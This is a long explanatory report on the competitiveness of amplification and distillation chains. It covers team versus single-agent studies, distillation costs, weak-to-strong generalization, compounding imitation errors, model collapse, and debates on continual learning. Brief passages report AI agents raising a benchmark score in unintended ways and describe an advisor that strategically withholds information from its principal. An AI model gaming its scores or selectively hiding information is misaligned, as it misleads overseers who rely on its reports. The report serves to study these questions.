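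The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. Giving each worker more moves is much more expensive, because two workers rarely agree on a long sequence unless neither has made a mistake. By the paper's formula, giving each worker 10,000 moves at the same error rate would raise the cost more than 10,000-fold.

This is good evidence that a tree of weak workers can carry out a known plan very reliably, but not that it could find the plan, since the prompt supplied the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues stress. They leave open whether some important problems have no usable decomposition, or none that anyone could feasibly discover. In Yudkowsky's example, the difficulty is working out the steps towards the new method, and voting doesn't help with that.

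Voting also corrects only the mistakes that voters don't share. Even in this very uniform task, one move took 18 rounds to settle. If every copy of a model misunderstands a question in the same way, the wrong answer wins, whatever margin the developers require. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test something closer to amplification, in which agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising early results, but only on multiplying large numbers.

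### When a team beats one agent

Most real tasks don't come with a plan. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents (language models that act through tools) with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study kept the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each task and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

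| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis improved because it divides naturally. One agent could read regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

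Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, amplification by teamwork will gradually stop helping as M improves. A loop that helps a weak model with a set of tasks may not help its successor with them, and the developers will have to keep finding harder tasks that still divide well into subtasks.

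Coordination also added overhead, which Kim and colleagues put at between 58% and 515%, depending on how the team was organised. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that several studies have found that gains level off or reverse as the number of agents grows, because the agents repeat one another, lack variety and spend more effort on coordination.

These figures don't settle what a chain could achieve. The teams had no more than four agents, no person coordinated them, and two of the six tasks had samples of only 20 problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier. A developer could also train models specifically to split problems and combine answers, as a chain requires. But the comparison used equal budgets, and a chain that has to match a rival with the same resources faces a similar constraint.

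### Thinking longer

Amplification can also mean letting a single model reason for longer before it answers, without passing its work to other models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this approach with a team of models on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same total number of tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning.

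They expected one agent to win for a reason that comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team send one another. The messages come from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can omit important details from the original but can't add new ones, so an agent that makes perfect use of C can do at least as well as any team that sees only the messages.

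The argument is correct but limited, because it covers information, not computation. A page of equations may fully determine an answer that still takes years to work out, and extra workers could help with the solving. Real models also use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when that happens.

Their results mostly fit the argument. A single agent scored highest, or statistically tied with the best team, at every token budget except the smallest. Single agents averaged 29% correct across the models and question sets with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning, and 39% with 500. Teams that worked through a question in sequence improved only from 36% to 38%.

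Much of the teams' apparent lead at 100 tokens comes from Google's Gemini models. On one set of questions, a sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 65%, while a single agent scored 37%. But Gemini's budget control was unreliable, and several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call with the same nominal budget. Tran and Kiela conclude that much of the reported advantage of teams comes from uncounted computation.

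Longer reasoning can amplify a model in a chain without anyone having to find a decomposition, so it avoids some of Wentworth's objections. But it also gives up the small, separate pieces that made a tree of humans easy to reason about. Models have so far learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 learned this way, and one of the models in this comparison learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A chain that excludes teachers trained with reinforcement learning may gain less from the same extra thinking.

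### The same loop with a reward

Direct trainers can amplify too. They can have a model reason for a long time about a mathematics problem, or write many versions of a program, and then train the model on the attempts that pass an automatic check. AlphaZero used the same loop, with the result of the game as the check. The check removes wrong amplified answers. In a safe scheme without an external reward, H has to do this.

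Christiano and colleagues write that if an external measure of quality existed, an AI could search for whatever worked best, and no human would need to propose a decomposition. Yudkowsky made a related point with an imaginary Go program that plays better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training a new network to imitate the longer run won't make it stronger without limit, because nothing outside the loop measures whether its moves are getting better.

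Amplification therefore gives the safe scheme no advantage over a rival who trains directly. Where answers are easy to check, the rival can amplify at least as well and also filter the results. The rival can also run more copies of its finished system, and for longer, starting from a stronger model. The gap should be narrower for questions such as which transit system to build, where direct trainers have no reliable check either. Both approaches are then limited by human judgement, and a good method of splitting up questions could help a great deal.

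Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up, released a family of open language models in April 2025 and said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification. By the company's account, a model uses extra computation to reach better answers, and training then builds the improvement into the model. The company reported that its models scored higher on benchmarks than other open models of the same size.

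These are the company's claims about its own products. The company started from existing models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and comparing finished models can't separate what the loop added from what the starting models and the rest of the training contributed. The amplification it describes is extra computation, and no person answers each question with the model's help. If the claims are right, the loop is useful to a developer who can combine it with any other method.

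## How much capability does distillation lose, and what does it cost?

How much capability survives distillation depends on the relative strength of the teacher and student. Most commercial distillation uses a large teacher to train a smaller student, which makes an existing ability cheaper to run but doesn't extend it. A chain has to extend abilities, which its developers can do by amplifying a model and training a student of the same size on the results, or by having a weaker teacher train a student that starts from a stronger pretrained model. The best measurements come from large teachers with small students, the arrangement that helps a chain least.

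### A large teacher and a smaller student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation beats ordinary training. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next token of real text, whereas the distilled students learned to match the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible next token. The team scored all the models on how well they predicted real text.

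The distilled students did better on a modest budget, but ordinary training always caught up when the budget was large enough. This is because plenty of real text brings a model close to the best its size allows, while a student is also limited by its teacher. Ordinary training takes longer to catch up at larger model sizes, so distillation stays worthwhile for larger students over a wider range of budgets.

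This comparison treats the teacher as free. The full computing cost is roughly

3·F_S·D_S + F_T·D_S + 3·F_T·D_T

where F_S and F_T are the compute needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term pays for training the student, the second for running the teacher to produce targets, and the third for training the teacher. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 8 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, training the student costs 300 units, running the teacher 800 and training the teacher 3,840. The whole project costs more than 16 times as much as training the student.

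When Busbridge and colleagues counted all of this compute, ordinary training produced the better model at every budget. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A chain can meet that condition, since each predecessor can be a product in its own right. The developers then need extra compute only to run the teacher, which adds a third to the compute for training a student of the same size. An amplified teacher needs more. If each target takes five calls to the model, and each call processes as much text as the answer, running the teacher takes five-thirds as much compute as training the student, and the developers must also pay for the human's time.

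In these experiments, improving the teacher improved the student only up to a point. After that, the student got worse because the teacher's predictions were too hard for it to copy, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. A chain that amplifies its model greatly before each distillation might therefore lose more capability than one that takes smaller steps, although smaller steps mean more rounds.

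### Distillation against reinforcement learning

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained the other without RL, to imitate the company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from 800,000 examples.

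| Test | RL alone | Distilled | Teacher (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy won every test. It kept between 87% and 97% of its teacher's score, although the teacher has 671 billion parameters.

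The teacher's ability came largely from RL, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation beats RL. An earlier version of the teacher, trained by RL alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. The student learned from the results of the teacher's RL training, but the comparison leaves out the cost of that training. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but warns that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. It also expects that the distilled models would improve substantially with added RL, which a direct trainer would use.

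### Correcting the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that its teacher wrote. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher would never have made, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates every token, so the training covers the student's own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves, while with RL the novice learns only who won.

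The penalty for each token is

log p(student) − log p(teacher)

where both probabilities take the student's text so far as given. If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero. Training reduces the average penalty over text the student writes. In one example, a small model answered a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher's penalties fell on the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, and the wrong final answer received almost none, since it followed from what came before.

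Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which compared further training methods for a small model that had already gone through ordinary distillation:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiments, the company raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same test from 60% to 70%. It estimated that reaching 70% by ordinary distillation would have taken 9 times as much compute if the teacher's examples already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

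Another Thinking Machines Lab experiment is closer to what a chain does, because the teacher and student were the same size. The company trained a model by RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. Distillation lost almost none of the teacher's mathematics score. The copy reached that score in fewer than 10 training steps, where RL had needed 70, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, while a student can quickly learn a strategy that has already been found. In a chain without RL, amplification has to find the strategies.

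By 2026 the technique had become common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) surveys its use in frontier models, including cases where a model acts as its own teacher. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a single-machine experiment in which a model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance, and without any reward for correct answers. Researchers still disagree about the details. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that using attempts the student wrote beforehand is often better than collecting new ones throughout training.

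These savings don't transfer directly to imitative amplification. The teacher has to supply a probability for every token the student writes, and a person working with copies of a model can't do that. The developers would first have to train a model to imitate the person, as Christiano and colleagues did to save human effort, and use it as the teacher. Any errors in that model would become part of the student's target. The method also works best when the student already gives some probability to what the teacher would do, which may be less true after a large amplification.

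### A weak teacher and a stronger student

A chain can also advance by moving to a stronger base model in each generation and letting the predecessor teach it. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as an analogy for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

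PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The student beats its teacher but is still 10 points behind the directly trained model. If the teacher had scored 78%, the same PGR would leave the student only one point behind, so PGR is little help in judging competitiveness unless one also knows the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

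Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. The worst results came from predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This matters for alignment because a safe scheme depends on models learning what people want.

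Burns and colleagues also built a short chain of models, each trained on labels from the slightly smaller one before it. For chess, this clearly beat training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. It helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting human preferences. Short steps are therefore useful when the problem is a large gap between models, but not when every step goes badly.

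A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. These students did better because they failed to learn some of their teachers' mistakes and fell back on what they already knew from pretraining. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then dropped as it learned the teacher's errors too. This is a problem for the safety case, which depends on the student staying close to a trusted teacher, because the student gains its extra capability by departing from that teacher. The 2023 results may also overstate how well this would work for more advanced systems. The strong models were pretrained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, and people can't write such text for tasks beyond human ability.

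Later work found similar limits. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are close in size, which again favours short steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the approach to interactive tasks, where strong models consistently beat their weak teachers but recovered at most 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. The approach also works less reliably when conditions change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students trained on corrupted photographs did worse than their weak teachers for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

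The amount of training matters too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a student on its teacher's labels for a simple artificial task. With 75 labels, the student memorised them all and stayed at about the teacher's level. With 2,000 it overtook the teacher, and with 20,000 it overtook the teacher early but got worse as training continued. Developers who have correct answers to test against can stop training at the right moment, but a chain working on problems without known answers would have to guess when to stop.

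In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving existing weak-to-strong methods for a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Claude-based AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days, about 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. A gap that looks large may therefore shrink quickly with enough cheap research.

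But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. The agents could also test their ideas against a score based on correct answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes raised the score in unintended ways. The same technical report argues that a general solution would make it possible to bootstrap towards problems whose results nobody can grade. A chain needs to do this, but a method tuned on one small pair of models doesn't yet make it possible.

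### Errors that build up during a task

A student can match its teacher on almost every single step and still do badly on long tasks. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability e at each of T steps, as long as it is in a situation its teacher would have reached. After the first mistake it is somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

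e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which grows as eT². With an error rate of one in 1,000, a task of 100 steps has up to about 5 wrong steps on average, and a task of 200 steps up to about 20. A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would average only eT wrong steps, or 0.1 and 0.2. This matters for competitiveness because the most valuable work tends to be long.

Training on corrections from the teacher brings the cost closer to eT. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, which lets the student act, asks the teacher what it would have done in the situations the student reached, and adds the answers to the training data. This gives the student examples of how to recover from its mistakes. Students trained this way learned to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. On-policy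 distillation builds on this idea. Using it in a chain with a human in the loop means that H must answer extra questions in every round, many of them about situations H would never have got into.

The quadratic cost is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a student that learns from complete demonstrations by maximising the probability of the teacher's actions, which is how language models normally train. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

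D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D measures the difference between the whole courses of action that student and teacher would take, |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.004 whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. However, the student has to be able to represent its teacher exactly, and longer tasks mustn't require a larger set of possible policies. A compact student of an amplified team may fail the first requirement.

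The problem is worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied tasks in which actions are quantities such as force or steering angle. They proved that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the teacher's behaviour is smooth and the physical system settles down on its own after a disturbance. For example, a deviation that grew by 10% at each step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

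The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations don't distinguish well enough. Corrections that steady one system make the other unstable, so a student that copies its teacher closely will go wrong on one of them. Changing the learning algorithm doesn't help if the demonstrations are of the same kind. The student can avoid the problem with a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, or with demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error.

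For actions chosen from a fixed list, such as tokens or chess moves, earlier results show that the growth is at most polynomial in task length. Imitation should therefore keep up more easily in writing and programming than in physical control, which is consistent with Hubinger's doubts about fine motor skills.

### Training on model outputs for many generations

Mistakes can also build up from one model to the next. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) defines model collapse as the slow decline of models that train on their predecessors' outputs. Rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose a model mentions a certain disease in one sentence per 1,000 on average, and it generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences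 can't learn about the disease or pass that knowledge to later models.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an analysis in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the one before, and the spread eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per generation and the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance falls by only 1% each time, but it is down to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500.

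Models can avoid collapse if the original data stays in their training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models trained only on the latest outputs headed towards collapse, while models trained on the original data plus the outputs of every generation so far avoided it. This held across a range of model sizes and designs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also lists regularly adding new real data as a remedy. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result that models can train on real data plus only the latest outputs without collapsing if those outputs make up a small share of the data.

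A chain is in a better position than the models in the simplest collapse experiments, because people add judgement in each round and amplification is supposed to make the outputs better than the model's own. But it can't keep all its old data. The original data in those experiments is the truth, whereas a chain's early answers come from weaker systems, and training on them would hold the successor back. Developers could keep the old questions, including the rare ones, and have the latest amplified system answer them again. They could also keep the human-written text used in pretraining. Both measures preserve variety, but answering the old questions again adds work to every round.

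Without amplification, even one round of distillation can reduce capability. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on its own answers, which should have changed nothing on average, but the model got worse at following instructions. According to the company, each small batch of answers differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so training gradually moves the model away from its starting point. On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher doesn't cause this drift. When the company taught a model about its internal documents, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Using the earlier version as a teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. A chain could use the same technique to restore behaviour that a successor had lost.

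Checking the outputs before training on them is another way to prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model in which a verifier discards samples that look wrong. In that model, some of the remaining error comes from the verifier's bias, and generating more samples doesn't remove it. In a chain the verifier is H, so a consistent bias in H's judgement would persist however many examples the developers collected.

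## Can an imitator discover what its teacher does not know?

A rival's directly trained model may acquire skills that no teacher has. If imitation can't do the same, a chain of amplification and imitation depends on amplification for everything new. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't even teach a model to keep learning. In his view, a model that imitates a person copies what the person can do now, but not the process that would let the person do more after another year's work.

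### A snapshot of a learner

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean learning that lastingly improves how a system acts, not just remembering new facts. His examples are AlphaZero, the human brain, and an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule that permanently changes its weights (the adjustable numbers in a network, or their equivalent in a brain) so that later actions are better. Such learners can start from almost nothing, reach expert level and find strategies that nobody showed them. Better notes can't replace this kind of learning, just as no filing system would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert.

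Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each move the Atari program makes as it learns Breakout, starting from random play. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play it was trained on. He expects it not to keep improving, whereas the Atari program would if its training continued.

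His reason is that the Atari program improves through millions of changes to its weights, each building on the last, while the frozen transformer has to reproduce all of this with its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads. One commenter explained that each layer works on the output of the one before, so a network with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 successive steps of learning in one pass, however much text it can see. Real training searches only among the things a fixed transformer can compute, whereas an ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would find the Atari program's learning rule and run it. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm will do after a million more steps is to run it for that many steps, and a developer who does that is no longer imitating.

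A language model can partly get around the limit set by its number of layers by writing an idea down, reading it back and building on it. Byrnes answered this with a thought experiment in which every trace of linear algebra is removed from a model's training text and the finished model is given a linear algebra textbook to read. Nobody had run the experiment, but he predicted that the model couldn't extend the subject. In his view, it would have to make sense of the whole book again for each word it wrote, using weights that don't encode the idea of a matrix, and its own notes would only add to the text it had to interpret. His opponent thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it could use, and that automating AI research may not require learning a subject this deeply, because the field's main concepts already exist.

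Some researchers have trained networks on records of other agents learning, in the hope that the networks pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes proposed ending the record well before the teacher stops improving, then checking whether the imitator gets past the best play it saw. He had read three papers of this kind and found no such result. A commenter who offered one of them as a counterexample later agreed that its graph didn't show this. Another commenter built a small network that imitated a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. It was trained on 50 steps and kept learning until the 100th. This is a real case of imitated learning, but the method needs little more than a running tally for each machine, which is far easier to hold in activations than a growing body of knowledge.

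### From Elo 2500 to 3500

Byrnes had put the same claim in the form of a chess test in an earlier exchange with Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose own proposal relies on imitation. The test uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated R₁ who meets one rated R₂ can expect to score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

points per game. A player rated 2500, which is grandmaster level, would therefore score about one point in 317 games against a player rated 3500.

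The test has three steps:

1. Train AlphaZero at chess by self-play until it reaches 2500, and stop.
2. Train a transformer on the record of that rise, using any or all of the versions of AlphaZero from 0 to 2500.
3. Let the transformer extend the record by itself, with no further changes to its weights and no self-play.

Byrnes is confident that this would not produce a player rated 3500, although AlphaZero could reach that rating with more training. It is easy to copy AlphaZero as it stands at 2500 but hard to copy the process that improves it. He sees the same difficulty in copying how a person goes from a confused grasp of a new field to mastery over several years.

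Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He saw no reason for imitation to cope worse with new situations than other kinds of training, and thought better algorithms could imitate people faithfully over longer periods. At first he agreed that the chess test would fail. When he realised Byrnes meant to include future methods of imitation, he said it would work, provided the imitator could use the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and play about as many games.

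This condition changes the test, which allowed no further games. It also matters for competitiveness, because an imitator that has to play as many games as AlphaZero saves nothing on that part of the training, and its developers have already paid for the record it learned from.

The writer Gwern Branwen thought that Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to get a network to search, and described how a language model could search in Go within its context, the text it can take into account at once. The model writes out a board position and estimates how good a move at each of the 361 points would be. It then writes out the positions that follow from the 14 moves it rates highest and from 14 replies to each, which makes 210 positions and roughly fills a context of 200,000 tokens. It uses these to correct its estimates for the original position. Training then adjusts the model to predict the corrected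 estimates straight away, and the process repeats with the next position.

Byrnes did not particularly object to this, because the model's weights change in response to a search that corrects its own estimates without a teacher. If it works, it shows that a language model could do roughly what AlphaZero does, probably less efficiently, but not that a frozen imitator could.

### What should change the weights?

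Wyeth and Byrnes agree that a system must be able to change to keep learning for years, but they disagree about which objective should drive the changes. Wyeth wants imitation to be the only objective. Training would compare the system's behaviour with a person's over a long period, including the progress the person makes, and so favour a system that learns the way the person does. The system might even update its own weights while in use, by a rule it had learned through imitation.

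Byrnes suggested a way to make sense of this, which Wyeth accepted. The developers write down a large family of learning algorithms, one of which matches how a particular person thinks and learns, and imitation finds that one. But Byrnes asked why anyone who could do this would need a chain, when they could run a million copies of the person on AI safety at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that a copy might not stay faithful for 1,000 years of experience, that splitting work into many short parallel stretches loses a lot of capability, and that people will eventually want systems that are qualitatively better than humans, as well as faster.

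Cohen and Hutter's safety argument no longer applies if something other than imitation changes the weights. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

Wyeth also allows that the learner produced by imitation might be weaker than the algorithm used to train it. A weaker learner would be good enough for his purposes, but a rival could use the stronger algorithm directly. So even if Wyeth is right that imitation can capture learning, the imitator may learn more slowly than its competitors.

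A chain has an advantage over the frozen transformer in Byrnes's examples because it trains new weights in every generation. Byrnes accepts that models repeatedly trained on their own outputs would count as continual learners, but he doubts that a closed loop of language models would develop and absorb useful new concepts. When a commenter cited a new system that did well in mathematics, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed. Wyeth leans slightly the other way and thinks occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning may be enough. Another commenter imagined models that learn on the job for a few months through very long contexts, after which a training run builds the successful results into the next model. A chain could do this too, if someone checked which results were successful.

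Byrnes also applies his argument to language models trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights too are fixed once training ends. The argument therefore puts a chain at no particular disadvantage against rivals who use such models, but the chain would fall behind a rival who invented a system that keeps learning from its own experience.

### A chain with a smarter advisor

Wyeth developed his proposal, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, with the alignment researcher Abram Demski. It starts with a principal, who is a person or perhaps a committee. The developers build an AI advisor slightly more intelligent than the principal, and the two communicate under strict rules about which advice the principal may ask for and use. The developers record what the two do together and train a successor to imitate them. The successor becomes the next principal and gets a smarter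 advisor.

In this scheme, new knowledge comes from the advisor, so the imitator doesn't have to discover anything. The developers train the advisor by ordinary methods to give advice that the principal can use, such as mathematical proofs that a program can check. Imitation then preserves what the principal and advisor achieved together.

The rules have to protect the principal from an advisor that selects what to reveal. One of Wyeth's examples is a choice between a certain $6 and a gamble. There are ten puzzles with solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, and each solution is either a winner or a loser. The gamble picks one puzzle at random and pays $10 if it is a winner. Before choosing, the principal hears from the advisor:

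- **The advisor solves seven puzzles, all winners.** The gamble is worth at least 0.7 × $10 = $7, so the principal should take it.
- **The advisor solves five, all winners.** Only $5 is certain. The advisor may have kept quiet about the other five because they are losers, so the principal may do better to refuse.
- **The advisor solves five, all winners, and the other five are too hard even for the advisor.** It can't have selected them for being losers, so each has an even chance of winning. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50, and the principal should take it.

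A small gap in intelligence is useful here because the principal can rely on there being things that the advisor doesn't know.

Nobody has worked out the full set of rules, which Wyeth calls an open technical problem. He puts the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if the developers do everything right. The scheme would also be slow. The principal has to turn down advice that can't be made safe, including good advice that a rival would use, and Wyeth expects the strictest rules to slow each round considerably. Byrnes's main objection is to the imitation step. A principal and advisor who work together for months learn a great deal, and he thinks their successor would inherit their conclusions but little of their ability to reach new ones.

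### Human games and self-play in Go

Go is the cleanest historical comparison between imitating people and learning from results. DeepMind reported in 2016 that it had trained the first network in AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network learned to predict the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, so fairly simple reinforcement learning made the network much stronger than imitation had.

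In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. The human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

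Better imitation would not have closed this gap, because even a perfect predictor of expert moves would only play like an expert, and AlphaGo Zero played moves that experts wouldn't. AlphaGo Zero did learn by imitating its own search, much as each model in iterated amplification imitates an amplified version of the previous one, but the results of finished games kept correcting that search.

The comparison is less discouraging for a chain in fields other than Go. A computer can score a game of Go with very little computation and play millions of games in three days. Nobody can test new drugs or changes to the tax system that way. Go also has at most a few hundred legal moves at a time, so even random play sometimes wins, and training can learn from those wins. A network that wrote random words would almost never produce a proof, so it would have no successes to learn from.

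### Does RL add abilities to language models?

For this reason, developers apply RL to pretrained models, which can already write and reason to some extent. In mathematics and programming, the reward comes from automatically checking each answer. Researchers disagreed sharply in 2025 about whether RL teaches these models to solve new problems, as it did in Go, or makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve.

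Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. RL raises its chance to 60% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second. The trained model is much more useful in practice, but it can solve fewer problems.

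Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their experiments, which covered models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, sometimes by almost 30 percentage points, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

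The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. They also assigned a high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so training seemed to have made certain existing lines of reasoning more common. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results.

Distillation had a different effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues tested. After learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that imitation can expand what a model can do when the teacher knows more, although this teacher had itself been trained with RL.

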